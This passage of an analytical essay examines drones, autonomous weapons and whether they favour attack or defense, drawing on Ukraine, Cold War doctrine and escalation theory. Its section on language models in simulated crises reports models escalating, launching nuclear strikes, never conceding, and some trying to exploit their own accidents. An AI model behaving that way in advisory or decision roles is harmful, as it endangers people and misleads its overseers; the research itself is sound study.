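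The same pattern appears in their model of the search for software flaws. If a program has 10 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 2 at random, the attacker finds on average 1.6 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds 5, and falls to zero if each finds all 10. In both models the defender can eventually cover every gap, and a point it has fully covered is nearly safe.

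Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets these conditions. Some interceptors always miss, so if both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. To reverse this, a ship would have to surround itself with a wall of interceptors, but the interceptors would get in one another's way long before the wall was complete. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider it plausible, though far from certain, that very large swarms will eventually favor the defender, but they expect growing swarms to help attackers first.

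### Running out of interceptors

Suppose a base has 50 interceptors and fires one at each incoming drone, with a 90% chance of success.

| Attacking drones | Interceptors fired | Drones shot down | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 60 | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 55 |

Suppose a defender has 50 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of stopping one drone. For the first 50 drones, the attacker has to send an average of ten for each one that gets through. Every drone after that gets through, so in an attack by 100 drones, about 55 would get through. Perfect interceptors would reduce that only to 50, while doubling the number of interceptors would reduce it to about 10.

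Simulations of swarms fighting each other also show sharp thresholds. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulated 50 attacking drones against 1 to 70 defenders and computed the best flight paths for each number. The defense went from failure to success within a narrow range of defender numbers, though where that range fell depended on the model. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found a threshold in the reach of the defenders' weapons, below which the attacking swarm was as effective as one 10 to 100 times larger. Both results come from particular simulated battles. If real swarms behave similarly, small errors in estimating each other's strength could lead two governments to opposite conclusions about who would win.

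The price of an interceptor limits how many a defender can afford. In 2025, the newest interceptor for the American Patriot system cost about $4 million. Most estimates of the price of the Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers, ranged from $20,000 to $50,000. At $35,000 each, the 100 drones in the example cost $3.5 million, while 50 Patriot missiles cost $200 million. Firing a $4 million missile at a drone can still make sense if it saves a power station, but the missiles soon run out. Their manufacturer delivered roughly 600 in 2025. In most months of the second half of that year, Russia launched more than 5,000 long-range drones, including decoys, at Ukraine.

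Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, small, fast aircraft that ram their targets or explode beside them. One model, the Sting, cost about $2,500 in 2025. Even if only half hit, the defender spends an average of $5,000 to destroy a $35,000 drone. Russia has introduced faster, jet-powered drones, and President Zelensky discussed the ongoing effort to stop them in comments carried by the news site DonPress on November 28, 2026.

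Even with cheap interceptors, a defender may have to spend more than the attacker, because the attacker chooses the target. If a country has 20 sites to protect and each interceptor has the range to cover only one, it needs 50 at each site, or 1,000 in all. These cost $2.5 million, compared with $1.4 million for an attack by 40 drones on one site. The interceptors at the other 19 sites remain available for the next attack, so the cost comparison improves for the defender over a long war. It is worst for the defender on the first night, when an attacker hoping for a quick victory would strike.

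### What the war in Ukraine shows

Ukraine is the best test so far because both armies have huge numbers of drones. The clearest effect is what soldiers call the kill zone, a strip along the front where drones make almost any movement deadly. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) puts the zone's depth at about 10 to 20 miles on both sides of a front more than 700 miles long. The vast majority of casualties occur there.

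The zone has grown quickly. DonPress, citing the French analyst Clément Molin, reports that it was still a narrow band beside the first line of defense in 2025, but that Ukraine's part of it now covers nearly all of the Russian army's near rear. In the first 5 kilometers, Ukrainian drones hunt soldiers who try to slip between positions. Out to about 30 kilometers, they attack infantry, gatherings of troops and supply routes. Beyond that, Ukraine uses winged drones and longer-range versions of its FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

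In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also reported that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Weapons that fail this often can dominate a battlefield only because they are cheap enough to lose in large numbers. Drones would also destroy less equipment on their own, since minefields and artillery slow or disable many vehicles before drones destroy them.

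Advances in Ukraine have become very slow. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the front, found that Russia gained roughly 400 square kilometers a month during 2025. In October 2026, Russia took or consolidated about 140 square kilometers and lost 167, according to ISW figures reported by Radio Svoboda. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reports ISW's judgment that Russia no longer held the initiative across the front as a whole.

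Russian troops seized or consolidated about 197 square kilometers in November but lost ground elsewhere, leaving a net gain of just under 20, according to Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*. At that rate, capturing another 1% of Ukraine would take about 25 years. Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded during the month, or about 3,400 for each square kilometer of net gain, though this is one combatant's estimate of its enemy's losses. The maps are uncertain too. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, counted the last week of November as Russia's sixth straight week of net losses, which is hard to reconcile with the small gain ISW reported for the month.

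Drones probably help the defender because attackers have to move. A soldier in a cellar is hard to find, but a column on a road is visible from the air for miles. Commanders can no longer gather a large force without exposing it. Drones also cannot hold the ground they clear, so the attacker still has to send people across it with food and ammunition.

Single-use weapons may also make an attack harder to sustain. In a simple model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, when two forces exchange aimed fire, the larger one benefits twice, because it has more guns firing and the enemy's shots are spread over more targets. A force of 100 tanks that destroys 80 equally good ones therefore has 60 left to continue the attack. If 100 single-use drones trade one for one with 80 others, only 20 remain. The attacker then has to bring up more drones before continuing, which gives the defender time to close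 the gap in its line.

Minefields, strong air defenses on both sides and the poor handling of many Russian attacks also contributed to the stalemate. Biddle's argument applies here, because a better-trained army might have achieved more with the same equipment. By Myre's account, the front has barely moved in four years, so it settled before small attack drones became dominant. Drones have therefore probably made an existing stalemate harder to break rather than created it.

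Long-range strikes show the opposite trend. On November 28, 2026, DonPress reported that drones had started a fire at an oil facility in Russia's Samara region, hundreds of kilometers from the front, and that Ukrainian forces had attacked a refinery in the Rostov region. Russia has used drones against Ukrainian cities and power plants throughout the war. By late 2025, Ukraine reported stopping about four in five, but around 1,000 a month still got through. Automation has so far made it harder to take territory and easier to do damage far behind the front. This should discourage governments from trying to conquer their neighbors, but it might not discourage coercion.

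More autonomy could change these results. Zachary Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* gives reasons to expect it to favor defense. A defender knows the ground and can prepare it to confuse an enemy's machines. Defensive weapons should also be cheaper because they don't have to travel. Russia's Uran-9, a robotic combat vehicle, performed badly in Syria, where it struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving. But Kallenborn also warns that states may start wars more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. Ukraine has already captured one position with only drones and ground robots. If such robots could carry supplies and hold a trench, an attacker would no longer need to send people across the kill zone.

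### Does the balance ever change for long?

Some writers on technology doubt that automation will do much to shift the balance between attack and defense in the long run. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overwhelmed the internet, because defenders gained from the same advances. Deaths in war as a share of the world's population varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-term trend, despite the arrival of the machine gun, the tank and the bomber. One possible explanation is that invaders must also defend the land they take, so a weapon that helps only with attack or only with defense changes the outcome less than it first appears.

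Critics reply that death rates are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance, because they also depend on how many wars governments start, how long they fight and how well they feed and treat their soldiers. More direct evidence shows large swings in the balance. Stronger fortresses made attack increasingly difficult in twelfth- and thirteenth-century Europe. Heavy guns removed that advantage from the late fifteenth century, and defenders recovered much of it after about 1660. Machine guns and barbed wire stopped armies in 1914, but German armored divisions defeated France in six weeks in 1940.

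The critics have the better case on whether the balance changes. The long-run average is also little help to a state that has to survive a bad decade. But the skeptics are right that a change in weapons doesn't predictably lead to more or fewer wars. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Fearon's argument that easier conquest may even restrain cautious leaders, because it makes a war's outcome more extreme and harder to predict.

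Governments have often misjudged the balance between attack and defense. In 1914, most European leaders expected attack to win quickly, and they rushed their armies forward. In 1939, Britain and France expected defense to dominate as it had in the previous war, so they waited behind their fortifications. Governments that study Ukraine could misjudge it too, particularly if they plan for weapons whose software changes every few months.

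### Forces that defend well and attack badly

If defense has the advantage, a state might be able to protect itself without threatening anyone. In 1978, the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this depends on whether attack or defense is easier, and on whether states can tell forces built for one from forces built for the other. The possible answers combine into four possible worlds.

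| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | Arming still worries neighbors, but all can be fairly secure |
| **Forces look different** | Aggression is possible, but an aggressor's purchases give warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening others |

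Jervis thought Europe before the First World War resembled the most dangerous world, because its leaders believed attack was easier. If they had understood their own weapons, they could have lived in the safest one. For most of history, defense has had the advantage, but armies have been useful for both attack and defense. Ground warfare in Ukraine fits that description too, since Russian and Ukrainian units use much the same drones whether they are advancing or holding ground.

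During the late 1970s and the 1980s, a group of European researchers tried to design armies that could defend but not invade, an idea they called non-offensive defense. Horst Afheldt, a West German, proposed replacing much of his country's armored force with small infantry teams. Each team would use anti-tank missiles to defend a patch of ground it knew well, supported by rocket launchers farther back. Such an army could not have marched on Prague, and without massed tanks it would have offered few targets worth a nuclear warhead.

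The school's clearest principle, from the Danish researcher Anders Boserup, is that each side's defense should be stronger than the other's attack. Comparing two pairs of equal forces shows why this matters more than whether the two sides are equal.

| | Attack-heavy forces | Defense-heavy forces |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's strength when attacking | 150 | 100 |
| Each side's strength when defending | 100 | 150 |
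| If either side attacks | The attacker wins, 150 to 100 | The attack fails, 100 to 150 |

Only the defense-heavy pair is a military balance, although an inspector who compared only army sizes would find both pairs balanced. With attack-heavy forces, whoever strikes first wins, so each government has to fear that the other will strike first. With defense-heavy forces, neither state can win by attacking unless it increases its attack strength by more than half.

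Defense needs a large advantage over attack. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are best off when defense is much easier than attack, because they can deter an attack with few arms. They are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that still break out are large. A very strong advantage for attack makes war likely but keeps it shorter and less costly. A reform that only reduced attack's advantage from very strong to moderate could therefore leave states worse off.

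No NATO country adopted non-offensive defense in full, but the idea influenced the Soviet Union. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced the withdrawal of six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. The collapse of the Soviet bloc ended the debate, so nobody found out whether Afheldt's network would have held. Its small teams, spread evenly across the country, would have been vulnerable to a concentrated attack, like the thinly held front in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

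Drones could reduce that weakness, because their operators can strike distant points without moving. In the row of the invasion table with 2,000 troops on each side, the two points under attack have a total of 400 defenders, and 1,200 attackers break through. If the defenders' drones can also reach neighboring points, an assault on two adjacent points in the middle of the front faces 800 defenders, and only 400 attackers break through. The calculation leaves out any drones the attacker could use to hit those defenders first, so it shows the most that longer reach could achieve.

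Several governments are now building similar defenses. Ukraine's Drone Line program, announced in February 2025, aimed to create a strip 10 to 15 kilometers deep that Russian troops could not enter without heavy losses. Poland and the Baltic states are building bunkers and anti-tank obstacles along their borders with Russia and Belarus. In October 2025, the European Commission proposed a network of sensors and interceptors against drones, popularly known as the drone wall, with a target of full operation by the end of 2027. The plan also included drones for precision strikes on ground targets, which Russia could regard as offensive.

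### Can a drone be purely defensive?

A drone that can fly 20 kilometers to destroy a tank approaching the border can also fly 20 kilometers into the neighboring country. Diplomats faced the same problem at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that people can recognize the clear cases on either side of a boundary even when the boundary is blurred.

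Suppose one state in the defense-heavy pair buys dual-use drones that add 60 to both its attack and its defense. Its attack strength rises to 160, enough to overcome its neighbor's defense of 150. The neighbor has to respond, but it needs only enough of the same drones to add a little over 10 points to its defense. Since the response is much smaller than the purchase that provoked it, the race should slow down, as Jervis expected when defense has the advantage. If the first state had bought weapons that added only to its defense, its neighbor would not have needed to respond.

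Interceptor drones come close to being purely defensive because they can do little until an enemy aircraft arrives. But they can also support an invasion by protecting the invading troops. In 1973, Egyptian forces could cross the Suez Canal and attack Israeli positions only because anti-aircraft missiles covered the battlefield. Limiting the range of weapons is not a fully reliable way to keep them defensive either. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia in trucks and launched them at bombers on airfields thousands of kilometers farther from Ukraine than the drones could fly.

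It is probably easier to judge whether a whole army is built for defense than whether any one of its weapons is. An invasion needs armored vehicles, bridging equipment, fuel trucks and large numbers of soldiers near the border, most of which satellites can see. A state with 100,000 short-range drones and hardly any of these could harass its neighbor but not occupy it. Armies will become harder to judge this way if robots take over supply and infantry work, because an observer may not be able to tell a robot that carries food to a bunker from one that would carry it across the border.

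### Retaking land and helping allies

A purely defensive army has no good way to recover land it has lost. The kill zone protects whoever holds the ground, including an invader who has just arrived. Russia occupies about a fifth of Ukraine. In October 2026, Russian forces lost 167 square kilometers. Even if Ukraine kept up that pace and Russia made no gains, Ukraine would need more than 50 years to recover the rest. An aggressor could therefore try to seize a small area by surprise, dig in behind its own drones and leave the victim with the harder task of attacking.

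Even with unmanned systems, a country that has been invaded may need many soldiers to retake its territory. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay that criticizes Western faith in unmanned forces, argues that wars for national survival still demand large numbers of people. It cites the American general Matthew Ridgway, who warned against relying on air and naval forces to do the army's work cheaply. Britain's army shrank by about 30% after 2000 while the country invested in unmanned systems, so it would have fewer soldiers to send if those systems failed to retake ground.

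Supporters of defensive forces can answer that the best remedy is to hold the border from the first hour, so there is little to retake. This requires keeping troops and loaded launchers in place during peacetime, which is expensive but threatens nobody. A state could also keep an armored reserve large enough to drive out a raiding force but too small to invade. Jervis mentions that a state could wait to buy offensive weapons until war seems likely. But in a crisis, its neighbor would see a state that had always called itself defensive suddenly acquiring the means to attack.

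Arming for defense only is harder for a state with distant allies, because forces that can cross an ocean to defend a friend can also cross it to attack an enemy. The United States and Japan faced this problem at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of American strength in its largest warships, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. Each fleet could then defend its home waters but had little hope of defeating the other across the Pacific. As a result, the United States could no longer reliably protect the Philippines, which Japan conquered in 1942, several years after it had left the treaty system.

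Taiwan is in a similar position today. The United States can help it without long-range forces by supplying mines, short-range missiles and drones in advance, which would threaten an invasion fleet far more than they would threaten the Chinese mainland. In 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with unmanned craft at the start of a Chinese attack. But these craft are meant to delay the invasion until the rest of the American forces arrive, including the ships, bombers and long-range missiles that China has most reason to fear.

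## Do autonomous forces make a crisis harder to control, and what could slow it down?

Filling the Taiwan Strait with unmanned craft would bring two automated forces within reach of each other while both governments were still deciding whether to fight. Altmann and Sauer argue that an encounter like this could start a war neither government wanted.

Their argument begins with a severe crisis in which each side has moved swarms close to the other's. At short range an attack would arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to assess it, so each side lets its software decide whether to evade or shoot back. Then one side's software makes a mistake, such as classifying a glint of sunlight as a rocket's flame or a malfunctioning drone's sudden turn as the start of an attack. Its swarm fires, the other swarm responds to what is now a real attack, and the fighting spreads before either government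 knows it has begun. No authority above the two states can halt both swarms.

The decision to let software shoot back is the step most open to doubt. A government could instead program its swarm to scatter, or to shoot down only what is flying toward it. Altmann and Sauer expect commanders to fear that a swarm that holds its fire won't survive. The same fear applies to missiles in silos, but it should be weaker for cheap drones, because 200 of them at $2,500 each cost $500,000 and no crew dies with them. The fear makes more sense if the swarm is an air base's only protection, or if a small early loss can decide the battle, as the sharp thresholds in simulated swarm fights suggest.

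Nobody knows how often such software would misread a sign, but even a low error rate adds up. Suppose each swarm wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 hours of continuous operation, a little over a year, and a crisis lasts 30 days.

| | 2 swarms | 40 swarms |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours of operation | 1,440 | 28,800 |
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 13% | 94% |
| Chance that one gets past a person who catches nine in ten | 1.4% | 25% |

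The calculation treats errors as independent, but a storm or a jammer could cause errors in many swarms at once. A false alarm also leads to war only if the response does real damage and the other side retaliates. Altmann and Sauer add that the mechanism requires autonomous forces on both sides.

### Why a stock exchange can stop a crash

Programs that work well separately can produce absurd results when they interact. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. Altmann and Sauer use this episode to support their argument. One program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the other at 0.998 times the first one's. Each rule made some commercial sense, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round. At that rate, a $35 book passes $23 million after 57 rounds. Testing either program alone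 would not have revealed the problem. Rival armies face the same difficulty, because neither can test its swarm against the other's real software before a crisis.

Altmann and Sauer draw their main comparison with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. An automated program was selling $4.1 billion of American stock-index futures, which are contracts tied to the market's future level. It set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day at its lowest point and recovered most of the sudden drop within about 20 minutes.

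Altmann and Sauer credit the recovery to "circuit breakers", rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast. The fall was too small to trip the market-wide breakers, but an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds, without waiting for a person to understand what was happening. Buyers returned, and the price began to rise.

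The crash shows how runaway escalation between two armies might start, but it is a poor guide to how it might end. As Altmann and Sauer acknowledge, a stock exchange can impose its rules on every trader, and no one can do that to rival states. Even an authority with that power would face difficulties that a stock exchange doesn't. A halt in a battle helps whichever side is losing, while a five-second halt in trading favors nobody in particular. The exchanges could set a precise price change that would trigger a pause because they saw every trade, but a trigger for armies would be harder to set because each would see only part of the fighting. The exchanges also canceled more than 20,000 of the strangest trades afterward, whereas losses in battle, such as a sunken ship, can't be reversed.

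### When someone wants the war

Altmann and Sauer also argue that unmanned forces could encourage deliberate attacks. These forces spare soldiers' lives, which makes an attack less politically damaging, especially in a democracy. They can also be cheap enough to throw away, and a swarm that arrives from many directions at once is hard to stop. In October 2016, the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, small aircraft that fighter jets can release in flight. A drone of that size carries a few hundred grams at most, enough to kill a political leader or wreck a radar antenna. Altmann and Sauer concede that a cheap weapon isn't necessarily more likely to be used, but they think the combination of low cost, fewer soldiers at risk and swarms that are hard to stop would tempt a government to attack first.

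In Fearon's bargaining model, a lower cost of war for the attacker narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting but doesn't eliminate it, so cheap forces alone don't give two well-informed governments a reason to fight. A government is most tempted to attack when it expects to win before its rival can respond. Ukraine's experience with massed drones suggests that an attacker can do this more easily against a few poorly protected sites on the first night than against a whole country.

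### Accidents with automated air defenses

Automated air defenses have been in service for decades, and their accidents are the best evidence of how such systems respond to false signs of a threat. In February 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The automated Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri*. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American plane that was towing its practice target. Both aviators ejected safely.

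The Patriot accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were worse. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aviators. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, attributes these deaths to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that with about 60 Patriot units in the field and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, there were millions of chances to misidentify a plane. As in the swarm example, the number of opportunities made a very unlikely mistake probable.

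These accidents are weaker evidence about escalation, since almost all of the victims were on the same side as the weapon and had no reason to retaliate. In a partial exception from the same campaign, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar after receiving a warning that a hostile radar had locked onto the aircraft. Nobody was hurt, but a false identification by one system had led to an attack on that system within moments, even between allies.

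Putting a person in charge doesn't reliably prevent such errors. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. People also make mistakes by trusting machines too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored instruments with or without an automated aid. Those with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than those with none. They missed events the aid missed and followed its advice even when other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

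### Losing a drone and losing a pilot

Unmanned forces may also calm a crisis, because leaders care less about losing a machine. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this difference with 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. In every team's scenario, a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams, the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and for the other three, it was a plane whose four crew members died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes. None of the four that lost a drone did, instead choosing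 measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, and a show of force near the disputed area.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven would have proposed strikes whether or not the aircraft had a crew, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also checked the result with a survey experiment on military officers. Real cases match the result less closely. In 2019, after Iran shot down a $130 million American drone, the United States responded with a cyberattack. But in 1969, when North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane and killed 31 Americans, the United States mobilized a large force and then didn't strike.

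Drones may make each confrontation less likely to escalate, but that benefit could disappear if they cause more confrontations. *The Remote Revolution*, a Pardee School report on a talk by Lin-Greenberg, says drones tend to make conflicts less intense but more frequent, because leaders send them more readily. If drones halved the chance that each confrontation escalated but tripled the number of confrontations, the expected number of escalations would still rise by half.

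Lin-Greenberg's games also leave out the case Altmann and Sauer fear most, in which two swarms fire at each other. The players had half an hour to discuss the loss of one remotely piloted aircraft. A fight between swarms would leave no time for such a discussion, and the targets might include ships with crews. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a harsher response, particularly from a state with few drones to spare.

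*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study, ran another war game, in which an automated weapon was central to the crisis. The players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. An American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team recommended rules for using a new AI weapon after being told whether it was accurate and whether its crew was well or poorly trained. In the next stage, the weapon misfired and killed or injured Chinese militia members.

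Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations, although China's attitude after the misfire did affect what they proposed next. Forty-eight teams may be too few to reveal a small effect of accuracy or training. Still, it is worrying that experts who advise on such weapons did not clearly treat an unreliable one more cautiously.

### Language models in simulated crises

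Researchers have also run simulated crises with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because armed forces increasingly use them for analysis and planning. In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) let five models, including GPT-4, make decisions for invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five tended to escalate early on, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and that a few runs ended in violent or nuclear attacks. Peaceful actions remained more common.

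The best-known study of 2026, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), produced far more nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could be quite different. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for battlefield targets. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly they were losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

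Payne's rules partly explain this. After each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made a concession would usually lose territory. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a time limit and in every game with one, since a side that was behind at the deadline lost the game.

The games also included accidents, which make them relevant to Altmann and Sauer's argument. Any nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of turning into something more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, which is unsurprising because at 10% per action, 20 such actions have an 88% chance of producing at least one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents, after the model had chosen a final warning in one case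 and a wider but still limited nuclear campaign in the other. Accidents did not always make the models more cautious, and some tried to take advantage of their own accident because it made them look reckless.

Two studies from August 2026 got very different results on how often AI models choose to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 short scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models chose either to threaten or to use them 8% to 23% of the time. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, and the instructions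 didn't mention civilians. Five of the nine models launched a nuclear strike in nearly every condition.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much depends on the setting.

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| One question about a crisis, with five possible answers | Under 2% of answers |
| Long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Long game with a deadline | 100% of games |
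| Last move of a game against a defenseless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game and only one in a single question. They also don't establish a model's general tendency, because results can change with the language of the prompt or even when the same question is repeated. In one version of Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when the prompt was in English and 17% when it was in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues put each question to the models five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of those prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

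That inconsistency is a good reason not to rely on a single answer from such a model in a crisis. It is much weaker evidence about human commanders, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues did, and found that GPT-4 chose 10 of 21 possible actions about as often as the experts and the other 11 at different rates. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so the models are poor stand-ins for any particular leader. Human war games have a similar weakness, since players know that nobody will die and may take risks they would avoid in a real crisis.

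Simulations are better at finding ways a crisis could go wrong than at estimating how often it would. The accidents in Payne's simulation show how a limited attack could turn into an all-out one, but Payne chose the accident rate. None of these studies tests the software that would control a swarm. That software would probably not be a chatbot, and it would have to react in fractions of a second. The most important step in Altmann and Sauer's argument therefore remains untested in public.

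### Would armed forces give up control?

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks that warnings like Altmann and Sauer's overstate how careless armed forces would be. Armed forces want weapons that work as intended, without starting fights by mistake. Difficulty in testing AI systems is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting them. Political leaders also want to decide for themselves whether to escalate. Altmann and Sauer accept some of this, noting that commanders have a reason to keep a person in the chain of decisions because machines might destroy their own side's forces.

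However, a government that wants to keep control may still give it up for fear of losing to a rival. In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions and would delegate authority only in fields that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. If both governments reason this way, each may automate because it expects the other to. Reliable weapons don't remove the danger either, because it comes from the two sides' systems interacting, and reliability tests cover only one side's system.

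Horowitz expects the risk to change as people gain experience. At first, users tend to trust a new technology too much. After some failures they trust it too little, as Union generals did with repeating rifles in the American Civil War, and eventually their expectations match what it can do. In this account, the most dangerous time is early, when people are enthusiastic enough to field a system that still has unfixed faults. Both sides in Ukraine field new software within months and have little time to learn its limits, so wars could keep returning armies to that early stage.

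Horowitz's reply is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for drones. A government that would never let a machine launch a nuclear missile may be willing to let one shoot down drones, because a single mistake seems tolerable. The danger in Altmann and Sauer's scenario comes from many such small decisions, each of which might pass a sensible safety review.

### Hotlines and rules for encounters

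Governments have several ways to keep an accident from becoming a war, most of them developed during the Cold War. These confidence-building measures require less of governments than arms control does, because each side keeps its weapons and changes only how it communicates or behaves.

A hotline lets a government explain an incident before its rival responds. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carrier planes took off toward it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. In May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and hundreds of drones for four days. The fighting largely stopped after a call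 between the two armies' directors of military operations, who have their own hotline.

A hotline only helps if the other side answers, and China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Even an answered call would come too late to stop the first exchange between two swarms. It could still prevent a second if communications survived the first and the government on the other end believed the explanation.

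By 1972, several American and Soviet warships had collided while shadowing each other at close range. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement that year, the two navies agreed to stay clear of each other's formations, to signal their maneuvers and not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Their officers also met every year to review complaints. American officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in 1982–83. Horowitz judges that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. It could not prevent deliberate provocations, such as in 1988, when two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

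The United States and China adopted comparable rules for ships and aircraft in 2014, but the Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to late 2023. In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. The two defense ministers spoke by phone the next day, and the United States did not retaliate militarily. The call may have helped prevent escalation, but so did the absence of a pilot, as Lin-Greenberg would predict.

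Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on the 1972 accord. Its members would notify one another when they deployed systems that use machine learning and would have a forum for discussing accidents. For example, a navy might announce that 30 unmanned boats would patrol a certain area for a week and that none would approach a crewed ship. If one did, the rival's commander would have some reason to suspect a malfunction before assuming an attack.

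Software makes such an agreement easier to follow in one respect, because a programmer can write a rule into every drone at once, while an admiral has to rely on hundreds of captains to obey it. But outsiders cannot see how autonomous a drone is, and a government that blames a software fault has no simple way to prove it, since showing a rival the code could reveal the weapon's weaknesses. A state might also claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, or see an advantage in letting a real accident look deliberate, as in the reasoning of some of Payne's models. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, so its main value in a crisis would come from habits and contacts that officers had formed earlier.

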